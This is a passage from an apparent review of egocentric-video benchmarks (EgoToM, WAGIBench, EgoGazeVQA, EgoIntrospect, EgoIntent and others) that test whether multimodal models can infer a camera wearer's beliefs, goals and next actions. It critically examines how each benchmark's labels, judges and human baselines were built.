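The reference belief in EgoToM is GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of what the wearer did next. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it without seeing the video, and the wearer never reported the belief. In the worked sewing example, the wearer, C, trims the thread and passes it through the needle, and the inferred belief is that C thought the thread was too thick. C could equally have thought the end was frayed. Both beliefs lead to the same actions, so watching the rest of the recording wouldn't show which one C held.

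Li and colleagues tried to remove questions with more than one defensible answer, but they accept that a wearer can hold several beliefs at once and that marking only one as correct can be too rigid. They suggest also comparing a model's choices with the spread of human choices. This would be useful because people disagreed with the reference belief nearly 30% of the time, and we can't tell from the scores whether the people or GPT-4 Turbo misread the situation.

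Another problem is that most of these beliefs may be true. In one EgoToM question, the wearer is building a computer, and the correct answer is that they believe the processor assembly needs more components. A model can answer correctly from the unfinished computer alone, without inferring what the wearer thinks. This is why psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs. An answer based on the state of the world is wrong only when the person's belief is false. EgoToM's instructions and checking rules do not call for cases in which the wearer is mistaken, so it may contain few situations like the empty cupboard.

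*EgoTaskQA*, an earlier benchmark published by Jia, Lei and colleagues in 2022, used a simpler kind of belief. It has 40,000 questions about 2,000 first-person videos of people doing household tasks, some of them in pairs. Crowd workers labelled how each action changed the objects involved, and a program turned the labels into questions. One question is whether the person could still change the shape of an apple if they had not washed something. Li and colleagues find such questions too focused on single actions, and unnatural because their wording deliberately hides what the objects are.

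To study beliefs, Jia and colleagues had crowd workers watch both people's recordings and judge whether a person could see their helper or was otherwise aware of what the helper was doing. The majority view of three workers became the reference answer. These questions cover far less than EgoToM does, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are usually subjective, but the evidence is firmer because the two recordings show what each person could see. The same approach could produce examples of false beliefs, which EgoToM lacks. If one person moves the mugs while the other is out of the room, the recordings show that the second person didn't see this, and researchers can test whether a model predicts that the second person will look in the old cupboard.

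## WAGIBench and EgoGazeVQA: adding sound, phone data, history and gaze

Most of the tests described so far give the model little besides pictures. Smart glasses could also use the wearer's speech, phone data, past behaviour and gaze. In *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of Meta's research, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) write that an assistant coaching someone through a task has to take initiative instead of only reacting to requests, which makes any extra evidence about the wearer's intentions valuable. Two benchmarks from 2025 measure how much such evidence helps. WAGIBench adds the first three sources, and EgoGazeVQA adds gaze.

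### Writing the goal before the recording

Veerabadran and colleagues published WAGIBench in October 2025. Its answers come from 165 scripts, which 348 paid participants acted out while wearing Project Aria glasses. This produced 3,477 usable recordings, about 21 per script. PARSE-Ego4D, an earlier benchmark with a similar aim, covers 10,133 Ego4D videos, but a language model wrote its answers from other people's narrations.

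"Goal" has a narrower meaning in WAGIBench than in earlier sections. Each goal is something a phone or a pair of glasses could do, such as running a search, setting a timer, sending a message or turning off a lamp. If someone is making tea, the goal in the usual sense is a cup of tea, but in WAGIBench it might be a four-minute timer. A model could correctly infer that the person wants tea and still fail to predict what they want from the device.

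The scripts contain cues that point to the goal, such as the wearer looking at an empty ingredient box, singing to warm up their voice or having a trip in their calendar. Three raters checked each recording and marked the stretch in which the wearer followed the script. Participants recorded 264 hours, of which 155 passed a first quality review and 29 remained after the researchers cut everything off-script. The average clip lasts 30 seconds and shows little except the relevant behaviour.

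Every recording comes with four kinds of evidence, although most goals depend on only one or two of them:

- **Video**, which most models receive as 32 frames.
- **Speech**, as a transcript from speech-recognition software. The researchers discarded all other sounds, so a whistling kettle would not count.
- **Phone data** from seven apps, including the calendar, messages and search history. A language model invented all of it, and it contains a relevant clue in about a quarter of the recordings.
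- **History**, consisting of up to five earlier recordings by the same participant, converted to text, each with the request that went with it. For 25 of the scripts, one of the five shows the participant acting out the same script on another day.

### What the pictures leave out

In one recording, two people are talking at an outdoor court. The frames alone left many requests about equally likely, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's guess from them scored 0, though Veerabadran and colleagues call it very plausible. In the transcript, someone has been badly hurt, and one of the speakers decides to look for a chiropractor online. That one spoken sentence made a single request almost certain, and with the transcript the model proposed searching for a nearby chiropractor and got full marks.

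The same model's answers to four other recordings show what each kind of evidence can contribute (the score is in brackets):

| Added evidence | What it contained | Guess from frames alone | Guess with the added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The wearer wonders aloud how to file taxes | Play relaxing music (0) | Search how to file taxes (1) |
| Phone data | Cinema trips in the calendar and a trailer for *Inside Out 2* | Search for the cast of another film (0) | Search for showings of *Inside Out 2* (1) |
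| History | A request for white noise at an earlier bedtime | Search for lamp designs (0) | Start a relaxation exercise (1) |
| History | A request for music during an earlier visit to a cluttered garage | Search for water heater instructions (0) | Search for ways to organise a cluttered home (0) |

In the two speech examples, the speaker almost states the request. People who are alone don't usually say aloud what they are about to look up, so the recordings probably make speech seem more useful than it is in ordinary life.

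### Coarse and fine distractors

Each recording has two multiple-choice questions, one coarse and one fine, whose wrong options are other goals from the dataset. Software measures how similar each of these goals is to the correct answer. The coarse question takes its wrong options from the least similar 80% of goals, and the fine question takes them from between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity. Leaving out the top 1% excludes paraphrases of the correct answer, but it also removes some of the hardest wrong options.

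The software picks the first distractor at random from the permitted range. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that is least similar to its nearest match among the distractors already chosen, which spreads the options out. For the goal "search how to train a dog to sit", the fine distractors were searches about caring for a tree, finding uplifting videos such as dog videos, and memorising information. The coarse ones were a fact check about a Superman film, a morning meditation and a grocery list. Anyone who notices a dog can rule out two of the three fine distractors, so even the fine question often tests little more than recognising the topic.

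Eleven people watched the clips with sound and answered 584 of the questions, with three people answering each one. They chose correctly 97% of the time when the options were dissimilar and 93% when the options were similar. The best model scored 91% and 84% on the same questions.

Some of the models' errors come from failing to combine clues. In one clip, the wearer looks at some laundry and checks a coin purse. All three people chose a search for a laundromat, while half of the models chose one about cleaning a vacuum cleaner. Some of the human errors, though, were reasonable answers that didn't match the script. When a wearer sketched a vase, all three people chose drawing tutorials, but the scripted answer was pictures of vases and flowers, which three quarters of the models chose.

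### Checking the model judge

Models also had to state the goal themselves, and a model judge scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. To test whether the judge could replace human raters, Veerabadran and colleagues had people watch recordings and score seven goals that different models had proposed for each recording. They then checked whether the judge ranked each pair of goals in the same order as two of the raters.

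The judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time when it had both the scripted goal and the script's cues. A third rater agreed with the first two 75.2% of the time, so the judge was about as good as another person. When the judge had only a machine-written description of the video, its agreement fell to 63.0%. Measuring how similar the wording was to the scripted goal did worse, at 59.5%.

This is good evidence that the judge can rank answers, but weaker evidence that its absolute scores are accurate. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient could still put most pairs in the right order. The examples in the table above suggest errors in both directions. The relaxation exercise got full marks even though the scripted request was for white noise. Tips for organising a cluttered home got zero, but someone standing in a cluttered garage might welcome them. The check also covered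 only recordings whose relevant evidence was video or speech, so nobody has tested the judge against people on goals that depend on phone data or history.

### Choosing a goal and producing one

On the full dataset, multiple choice makes the models look far more capable than free answers do:

| Model | Multiple choice | Own words (mean score, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 43.1% | 0.32 |
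| InternVL2.5-8B | 67.4% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5% | 0.40 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.8% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 0.55 |

GPT-4.1's 0.55 is an average of scores that include half marks, although Veerabadran and colleagues summarise it by saying that models produce relevant goals 55% of the time. The average could mean that 55% of the answers were very relevant and the rest useless, or that 10% were very relevant and 90% borderline.

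Lucky guesses explain little of the gap, since GPT-4.1's multiple-choice score is still about 84% after rescaling it so that guessing counts as zero. The main reason is that the list of options removes most of the competing goals. Suppose the wearer looks at an empty pasta box, and the scripted goal is to add pasta to the shopping list. A model might give a recipe search a probability of 0.35, the shopping list 0.30 and a timer 0.15. If it has to propose one goal itself, it proposes the recipe search and is wrong. With the same probabilities, it would answer correctly if the options were the shopping list, a meditation, a translation and a search about vacuum cleaners.

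A model can also use the multiple-choice options to work out what to look for. It can easily miss a small line of text on a to-do list, but is less likely to when one of the options mentions filing taxes. To answer freely, the model must also get the details right, including the kind of request and its content, rather than just pick a letter.

The two formats rank models differently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B beat Llama 3.2 by 28 points at choosing a goal but did worse at producing one, although Llama received one frame and Qwen received 32. The second column is the better guide to how smart glasses would perform.

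The score of 0.55 is harder to judge because nobody asked people to produce the goals themselves, so there is no human score for comparison. People might do much worse than 93% without a list to choose from, because a cluttered room or an empty box can prompt several sensible requests. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1, but the same uncertainty would apply to them.

### Gains from relevant data and losses from the rest

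Veerabadran and colleagues measured what each kind of evidence contributes by comparing scores with and without it on the recordings where it was relevant. The largest gains over video alone were 35% in multiple choice and 30% in free answers. Speech helped the most, ahead of phone data and history.

One reason is that most of the phone data and history is irrelevant. Each phone record has almost 9,000 characters, of which perhaps one calendar entry matters. When the researchers supplied only the relevant part instead of everything, scores rose by up to 12% for phone data and up to 5.6% for history. Irrelevant material reduced larger models' scores less. Larger models also handled all four kinds of evidence at once fairly well, while small and medium-sized models did worse. This is a problem for glasses that have to run a small model on the device. Adding history can hurt performance in other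 settings too, as Pan and colleagues found with earlier video in *EgoIntent*.

The history results need careful interpretation because each earlier episode comes with the request that the participant made then. When one of the five episodes follows the same script, a model could do well by finding the most similar occasion and repeating the request. That is a reasonable way to use someone's habits, but participants had these habits only because the researchers told them to perform the same script several times. In one example, repeating the earlier request would not be enough, because the wearer was running low on bread but had previously added pasta to a grocery list. The model suggested adding bread only when the researchers removed the other four episodes, and it also suggested milk, so it got half marks.

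### Acted goals and an invented phone

The participants act out scripted goals rather than their own, so one who asks how to file taxes may have already filed them. The researchers also scripted the behaviour meant to reveal each goal, so the benchmark tests whether a model can interpret deliberate clues. In ordinary life, a person may want a recipe without making it obvious by looking at an empty box.

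The phone data is less realistic. The language model based it on invented people with no connection to the participants, and it can conflict with the video. In one recording, the wearer's calendar has a deadline for applying to the University of Washington, and the scripted goal is to look up the application. The model suggested searching for Christmas tree decorations because there was a decorated tree in the background, but the date on the phone was 16 June. The date on a real phone would have matched the season in the room, which might have been useful evidence.

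About two thirds of the goals are searches. This reflects how people use phones, but it makes the benchmark less varied than its nine categories of request suggest. The 3,477 recordings are also based on only 165 scripts, so many of the test cases are variations on the same situation.

WAGIBench's most important limitation for testing an assistant that acts unprompted is that the wearer always wants help. Veerabadran and colleagues assume that the user starts every exchange and the model only has to work out the request. A device worn all day would mostly record moments when it should suggest nothing. WAGIBench can't measure how often a model would interrupt someone who doesn't want help, such as a person sorting the recycling.

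### Giving a model the wearer's gaze

A head-worn camera follows the wearer's head but doesn't record where their eyes are pointing. When someone faces a worktop with a kettle, a toaster and three jars on it, the frame shows them all, and only an eye tracker can record that the person is looking at the second jar. *In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces EgoGazeVQA, which tests whether models can use this information. It has 1,757 questions about 913 clips from three datasets with eye tracking: Ego4D, EGTEA Gaze+ and Ego-Exo4D, a collection of skilled activities filmed from both first-person and outside views.

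The benchmark has three types of question, each with five options:

- **Spatial**: Where is the skillet relative to my gaze when I pour in the egg mixture? (On the stove, slightly to the right.)
- **Temporal**: What did I look at immediately after reading the recipe for the first time? (The toasted sesame oil.)
- **Causal**: Why did I interlock my hands on the patient's chest? (To place them properly for chest compressions.)

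Qwen2.5-VL generated the questions, correct answers and distractors from nine frames at a time, along with their captions and gaze coordinates. Human reviewers then removed questions that failed their checks. They found about 18% of the spatial questions inaccurate, 17% irrelevant and 16% unanswerable, while the causal questions had roughly half as many problems. Some doubtful answers seem to remain. One published example asks why the wearer switched to an Allen wrench to loosen a nut, and the listed answer is that a nearby bicycle was distracting them.

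Peng and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model gaze data. The simplest writes the coordinates of each gaze point into the prompt as text. The second draws a red circle on each frame where the wearer was looking. The third adds one extra picture, a heat map that combines the gaze points from the whole clip. Later points appear brighter on the map, and places the wearer looked at repeatedly appear brighter still.

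The heat map usually worked best. Its effect on accuracy was:

| Model | Spatial | Temporal | Causal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 → 51.1 | 47.1 → 47.6 | 75.6 → 77.3 | 57.0 → 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 43.9 → 45.7 | 38.8 → 45.6 | 70.4 → 80.3 | 51.0 → 57.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 50.4 → 53.2 | 51.1 → 51.0 | 73.3 → 75.7 | 58.3 → 59.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 40.8 → 43.2 | 34.5 → 43.5 | 32.5 → 74.4 | 35.9 → 53.7 |
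| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.1 → 64.3 | 45.2 → 50.3 | 79.3 → 84.3 | 60.5 → 66.3 |
| People, with gaze marked | 80.7 | 75.6 | 95.2 | 83.8 |

Every model except MiniCPM-o gained about two to six points on average. MiniCPM-o gained 42 points on causal questions, which is too much to attribute to gaze, since no other model gained more than ten. More likely, the original prompt didn't suit MiniCPM-o and the gaze prompts happened to work better.

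People did much better than any model, but they saw the gaze points marked on the video. Peng and colleagues don't report a human score without the gaze points, so we can't tell how much gaze helps a person answer the questions.

The gains seem to depend on having the right gaze points. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimate where the wearer was looking. Heat maps built from these estimates raised its average score by one point, compared with 5.8 for the measured gaze. On EGTEA Gaze+, where the estimates were fairly poor, the score fell slightly. An extra picture alone therefore doesn't account for the improvement, and the model can't easily recover the wearer's gaze from the frames. Peng and colleagues also found that measured gaze didn't help when the wearer moved abruptly, and that quick glances could draw the model's attention to irrelevant objects.

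### Does a question about gaze test intention?

Peng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of understanding the user's intent, but the spatial and temporal questions mostly test something else. Knowing that the skillet is to the right of someone's gaze doesn't reveal what they mean to cook, and the correct answer follows from the eye tracker's coordinates. Similarly, a model given people's heart-rate data would do better on questions about when each person's heart beat fastest, but that wouldn't show that heart rate reveals intention.

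The causal questions come closer, and the gains on them are the best evidence here that gaze helps explain behaviour. But the instructions to Qwen2.5-VL required correct answers to depend on gaze, so the gains don't show much about how often gaze helps with an ordinary "why" question. Despite those instructions, many of the questions don't depend much on gaze. Most models scored above 70% on the causal questions without it, and the chest compression question is easy for anyone who recognises first aid. The reasons given in the answers are also Qwen2.5-VL's interpretations, which nobody checked with the wearers.

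A training experiment casts more doubt on the need for gaze. Peng and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 500 questions from EGTEA Gaze+ and tested it without gaze data on the other two datasets. Its average score rose from 54.0% to 69.5%, and its spatial score from 40.4% to 67.7%. When they trained it on those two datasets and tested it on EGTEA Gaze+, its average rose from 52.0% to 65.4%. In both cases, the small model without gaze did slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter model, which had gaze data but not this training.

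Peng and colleagues think the training taught the model to attend to the relevant objects. It may have learned a real pattern in behaviour, that people usually look at what their hands are about to touch. But it may also have learned which answers Qwen2.5-VL tends to generate, such as "slightly to the right". Testing the trained model on the questions alone, without the video, would help distinguish these explanations.

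A better test of whether gaze reveals intention would use questions written by people who hadn't seen the gaze data. The correct answers would come from the wearer or from what the wearer did next, and researchers would compare scores with and without gaze.

### Requests from people's own days

The dataset *EgoIntrospect* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) comes close to that design. It contains 180 hours of recordings of 60 people going about their own plans. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, a smart ring, an Apple Watch and a wristband that measured signals such as pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They imagined that the glasses contained an assistant and spoke to it whenever they wanted something. Later they watched the recording and explained what they had hoped to get. The requests were partly prompted, because the researchers set minimum numbers for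 some kinds of command, but nobody told participants what to ask for.

In one test, the researchers muted each spoken request, and a model had to pick it out from four options. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 65.3%, although it may have had an advantage because a Gemini model wrote the options. People scored 79.3% on a small sample. Wang and colleagues also measured how two other models did with different evidence:

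| Evidence | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 43.3% | 30.5% |
| Video and gaze | 45.3% | 30.1% |
| Video, gaze and surrounding speech | 48.1% | 40.8% |

With gaze added, Kimi answered six more of the 289 questions correctly and Qwen answered one fewer. Surrounding speech helped more, as it did in WAGIBench, and here the speech didn't include the request itself. There is no clear sign yet that gaze helps predict what someone will ask for, but the models may be poor at using it. They saw gaze as a marker on the frames, and in several of Wang and colleagues' other tests the marker slightly lowered their scores.

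The bodily signals are harder to assess because Wang and colleagues tested their effect only on questions about emotion, where the model had to choose what the wearer had reported feeling, either alone or together with the reason. Adding the signals to video, gaze and speech raised some scores and lowered others, by only one or two questions out of 281. This is no evidence of a benefit, though a model with suitable training might still benefit. Even that model would need other evidence to identify a goal, because a racing pulse might mean that someone is anxious about a job interview or has just climbed the stairs.

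### When to offer help

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can judge when to interrupt, which WAGIBench leaves out. Participants marked the parts of their day when they would not have wanted an assistant to interrupt, and models judged whether an interruption would be acceptable in each of 269 clips. Kimi K2.5 was right 59.9% of the time, slightly worse than always saying yes (60.2%). Giving it one or two examples of the same person's earlier judgements raised its accuracy to 68.3%. Those examples provide information about the person that is missing from the current clip. *EgoLife*, covered in a later section, extends the personal record to a week.

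Deciding what to offer was also difficult. A Gemini model wrote about 26 suggestions for each segment of up to five minutes, and participants accepted an average of only about two. The researchers wanted a varied list, so many rejections were to be expected. Still, it is much easier to produce suggestions that fit the scene than ones the person wants. When given one accepted suggestion and three rejected ones and asked to pick the accepted one, the best model scored 55.8%, and people other than the participant scored 68.0%.

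An assistant that correctly infers what someone needs must still decide when to act, and when to stop because the person's plans have changed. In November 2026, Cai, Huang and colleagues tested this in *FuGIBench* with computer-generated videos of workers who need a tool, carry on with ordinary work or change course. At each moment a model must wait, prepare the tool or hand it over. Ten models without special training scored between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1, while always waiting scores 0.30. One system trained on similar videos reached 0.65. Another trained system prepared earlier than its closest rival but stayed active for an average of 5.6 seconds after the worker no longer needed the tool, versus 1.3 seconds for the rival. All the videos show synthetic tool handovers, so the scores may not apply to real workshops or kitchens.

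## EgoIntent: the purpose of each small step, judged before its outcome is seen

To hand someone the right tool, an assistant has to work out what they are doing before they have done it. In EgoIntent, Pan and colleagues tested this by dividing first-person recordings into steps of at most ten seconds and ending each clip just before the step's result appears. They asked models what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. The best score was 33.31 out of 100 in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, and 55.13 in the revised version, which is the source of the figures below.

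### One step: a glass of juice

In one published example, the wearer is in a living room, and the clip stops while they are picking up a glass of juice. The annotators wrote:

| Answer | Reference |
|---|---|
| What (the immediate goal) | Pick up the glass of juice |
| Why (the step's role in the procedure) | Want to drink the juice |
| Next (the action that followed) | Drink the juice |
| Plausible alternatives for "next" | Put the glass back down; move the glass to another spot |

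The "why" answer should give the immediate purpose of the "what", and models are instructed not to guess at the whole activity.

The model being tested gets only the clip, without the activity's name or any answer options. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores each answer out of 100, and the overall score is the average of the three scores.

Suppose a model answers "lift the glass", gives "clear the table" as the purpose, and predicts "move the glass somewhere else" as the next action. Under the judge's instructions, the first answer scores at least 90. The second scores below 40 because it names the wrong purpose. The third scores between 45 and 69 because it matches a listed alternative, and only the action that really followed can score higher. A predicted action that matches neither the real one nor a listed alternative scores at most 19, however sensible it is.

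The model's last two answers are consistent with each other, since someone clearing a table would move the glass. They may even fit the clip as well as the reference does, but they lose points because this person went on to drink.

### Making the steps and checking for hindsight

The benchmark has 3,014 steps from 32 Ego4D videos in 15 settings. Nearly half come from workshops, kitchens, garages and gardens. Each video has about 94 steps on average, so many steps share a person, a room and a task, and the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Pan and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole videos when they calculate margins of error.

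Annotators marked where each step starts, where its outcome appears and where to cut the video. Three specialists who had not worked on the annotation later audited 756 steps, and 724 passed every criterion. The most common fault was a "next" label that didn't describe the immediate next action, followed by "what" and "why" labels that overlapped. Pan and colleagues corrected the 32 faulty steps. If the other 2,258 steps have the same error rate, about 95 still contain a fault.

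The main danger in a test like this is hindsight leakage, in which information from after the cut affects the result. This can happen if a clip runs slightly too long and shows the outcome. In a separate check of 640 steps, reviewers found that the cut came early enough in 94.2% of them.

Pan and colleagues also measured how much a late cut would help. They gave four models the same 508 steps with the clip ending at four different points:

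| Where the clip ends | What | Why | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before the official cut | 45.6 | 51.9 | 35.6 |
| At the official cut | 49.8 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Once the outcome is visible | 57.6 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| Once the next step has begun | 55.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Revealing the outcome raised the "what" score by 7.8 points and the other two scores by only about two points. Revealing the start of the next step raised the "next" score by 13.2 points. Each leak mainly helps with the question it answers, which is good evidence that the official cut hides useful information. If 6% of clips show their outcome and seeing it adds 7.8 points, these faulty cuts raise the average "what" score by only about half a point.

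In the last row, the models could see the next action beginning but still scored only 52.5 for naming it. So a large part of the shortfall on "next" comes from describing small hand movements rather than predicting them. Even when the models can see a movement, they often can't describe it the way the annotators did.

Hindsight can also influence the labels, as it can in Ego4D Goal-Step. The annotators had to look past the cut to find the outcome and the next action, so they could already know that the person drank the juice when they wrote that the person wanted to drink it. Reviewers checked that the visible part of each clip supports the stated purpose, but reading the purpose makes it easier to accept.

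Some evidence suggests that this problem is modest. Seeing the next action begin improved the models' scores on the "why" labels by only 2.3 points, and it should have helped more if those labels depended heavily on what happened next. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may see the next action and still fail to infer the purpose from it.

In any case, the reference purposes come from these annotators, not from the wearers or, as in WAGIBench, from a script.

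### Scores on all 3,014 steps

Pan and colleagues tested 15 models. These are the four closed models and three of the eleven open ones:

| Model | What | Why | Next | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 58.0 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 58.0 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.1 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.3 | 48.3 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 38.0 | 43.0 | 22.8 | 34.6 |
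| Molmo2-8B | 35.1 | 41.0 | 20.6 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13.4 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

Every model did worst on "next". More surprisingly, 14 of the 15 scored higher on "why" than on "what", and the exception, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored only 0.2 points lower on "why". Scores in EgoOmniWorld also tend to be higher for "why", while the latest HD-EPIC scores are about equal for the two.

The most likely reason is that, as in EgoOmniWorld, the reference purposes are broader than the reference actions. "Organize laundry" is the purpose given for placing a folded towel on a bed, and it would suit almost anything the person did with that pile. A second set of scores is consistent with this explanation. Pan and colleagues had another model judge, Kimi K2.5, watch each clip and rate the answers without seeing the references. It rated models about ten points higher for giving a "what" and a "why"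 that fit each other than for giving answers that the video supports. Models are evidently good at producing a purpose that fits an action, whether or not that action is the one in the clip.

The main judge is accurate enough for averages but not for single answers. Three people scored 300 of the answers. The judge's overall scores differed from theirs by 9.8 points on average, but were higher almost as often as they were lower. On "next", the judge's score differed from theirs by at least 25 points in 18% of cases. Small gaps between models also mean little, because a missing answer counts as zero and the models did not all receive the video in the same form.

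The list has no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google's entry comes from its lighter Flash range, so the best score doesn't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. On *EgoActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.4 for naming the right verb, against 36.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 91.1 for a human expert. A model as strong as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better on EgoIntent too, mainly on "what" and "next".

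### People and models on the same 320 steps

Three people answered the questions for 320 steps chosen to cover every setting and video. Pan and colleagues rescored two models on the same steps, so the figures below aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| | What | Why | Next | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 59.7 | 56.2 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
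| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 43.2 |
| How often people thought they could answer | 91.6% | 84.9% | 70.8% | |
| People's score when they did answer | 85.5 | 86.1 | 85.9 | |

On these 320 steps, people and both models did better on "what" than on "why", while most models did the reverse on the full benchmark. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people work from the action to its purpose while models guess the purpose from the surroundings.

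It is unclear why the models' order flips, and Pan and colleagues offer no explanation. The smaller set has a more even mix of settings and step lengths, but so does the 640-step set used for other experiments, where Doubao kept its lead on "why" (63.6 against 57.0). Until the flip is explained, the contrast between people and models on these two questions supports only weak conclusions.

The last row of the table shows each human score divided by the share of questions people attempted, since a person who said that a question couldn't be answered got zero for it. The result is about 86 for all three. So people declined to predict the next action more often than they declined to name the current one, but when they did answer, they were no worse at it.

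This scoring rule puts people at a disadvantage because the instructions require models to answer every time, and even a poor guess can earn a few points. However, people could offer up to three next actions and a model only one, which may have helped people on "next".

The human lead over Doubao is oddly consistent, at between 16.0 and 18.3 points in all 15 settings, although each setting has only 21 or 22 steps. The margin of error for all 320 steps is about three points either way, which implies that chance alone should make the lead vary by around six points from one setting to another, but it varies by less than one. People very probably do outperform these models, but results this regular are hard to explain, and the individual answers would be worth checking.

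### How predictable is the next action?

Pan and colleagues grouped people's predictions by meaning to see how often a step had a single likely continuation. People settled on one next action for 38.1% of the 320 steps. Another 32.8% had several reasonable continuations, and for the remaining 29.1%, most of the three people saw no reliable basis for a prediction. People's answers were also less similar when the questions moved further from the visible action. On a scale up to 1, the average similarity was 0.79 for "what", 0.70 for "why" and 0.56 for "next".

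These shares allow a rough estimate of the best score anyone could get on "next". Say that naming the action that followed earns 95 points, naming a listed alternative earns 57, and a miss earns 10, which are about the middles of the judge's ranges. An ideal observer gets 95 on the steps with one clear answer. On the steps with several, suppose it picks the one that happened half the time and averages 76. On the unpredictable steps it gets 10. The total is

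0.381 × 95 + 0.328 × 76 + 0.291 × 10 ≈ 64

On these assumptions, the practical maximum is about 64 rather than 100, and Doubao's 45.5 on the same steps is about 70% of that maximum. The human results fit the assumptions, which imply an average of about 86 on the steps that people could answer, the same as people scored.

Some of the unpredictability comes from how finely the annotators divided the activity. In a kitchen example, the wearer's immediate goal is to grasp a packet of noodles, and the recorded next action is to pick the packet up. Opening the packet is listed only as an alternative, so a model that predicted it would score at most 69, even though the prediction fits the situation and is only one movement too far ahead.

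The judge that watched the clips scored the models' predictions much higher. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 30.4 for matching the next action but 72.7 for proposing a feasible one. The two scores come from different judges and shouldn't be subtracted, and feasibility is an easy standard to meet, since a person holding a glass could do many things. Still, a fair number of the predictions marked wrong must be reasonable.

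### Frame order and the last frame

Several frames in the right order show movement, which a single picture can't. To find out whether models use it, Pan and colleagues gave four of them the 640 steps in six versions. The full clip had up to 16 frames. The shuffled version had the same frames in random order, and the others had only the last frame, only the first frame, only the name of the setting, or nothing specific to the step. The overall scores were:

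| Model | In order | Shuffled | Last frame | First frame | Setting's name | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 48.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 7.8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 45.0 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 36.8 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.4 | 37.0 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Shuffling made little difference. Only Molmo2's score fell by a statistically reliable amount, 2.4 points. Models scored higher with the last frame alone than with the full clip, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 3.1 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.7 for Molmo2. Doubao's difference of 1.4 points could be due to chance.

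The setting's name barely helped the models, so they were not simply guessing from the type of place. Doubao and Qwen3.5-Plus scored even higher with no information at all than with the name, perhaps because a vague answer gets more partial credit than a specific wrong one. But the models needed surprisingly little of the action. From the first frame, three of them got about nine tenths of their score for the full clip, and Doubao got about three quarters. On "why", Qwen3-VL-32B scored 45.6 from the first frame and 48.8 from the whole clip. Most of what it could work out about purpose was apparently visible before the step got going, in the objects and the position of the hands. However, a quarter of these steps last less than a second, so the first frame may already show much of the movement.

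A still image of a hand on a glass could come from someone picking the glass up or putting it down, and often only the order of the frames shows which. The judge's instructions treat the wrong direction as a major error. If many steps were like this and the models could follow the movement, shuffling the frames should have lowered their scores a lot. Either few steps depend on direction, or the models get those steps wrong in any frame order.

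Research on other video tests suggests that both happen. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports 41 comparisons between true and shuffled order, 38 of which were inconclusive. But Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that the effect depends heavily on the question. Shuffling lowered the scores of smaller Qwen3-VL models and the Molmo2 family by 30 points or more on questions about the order of events or how something changed, but by only about one point on questions about which action a clip shows.

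Training also affects how much models rely on frame order. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames lowered scores on a test of motion by about 9 points for ordinary models, and by 24 to 30 points for models trained on examples whose answers depend on order. So current models can use order when a question requires it, and EgoIntent's null result may be due as much to its questions as to the models it tested. Pan and colleagues propose a harder subset in which the last frame would not be enough to answer the question.

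The last-frame result needs more caution than the shuffling result. The ordered and shuffled clips had identical frames and encoding, but the models received the last frame as an uncompressed-quality still image and the clips as video. The companies running some of the models may also have dropped or compressed video frames. Part of the last frame's advantage could come from its sharper picture.

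The scores are also less stable than the margins of error suggest. In the history experiment described next, the same four models scored three to eight points higher on what should be nearly the same input, 16 frames of the current step in order, with slightly different prompts. Compared with those higher scores, the last frame's score would be better only for Qwen3-VL-32B. Comparisons within one experiment are still fair because the prompt stays the same, but for Qwen3.5-Plus and Molmo2, the last frame's advantage is smaller than the shift between experiments.

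Nobody tested people with the last frame alone. If people also did as well with one frame as with the clip, the result would show that the steps are easy to understand from a still image, rather than a weakness in the models.

### Fifteen seconds of history

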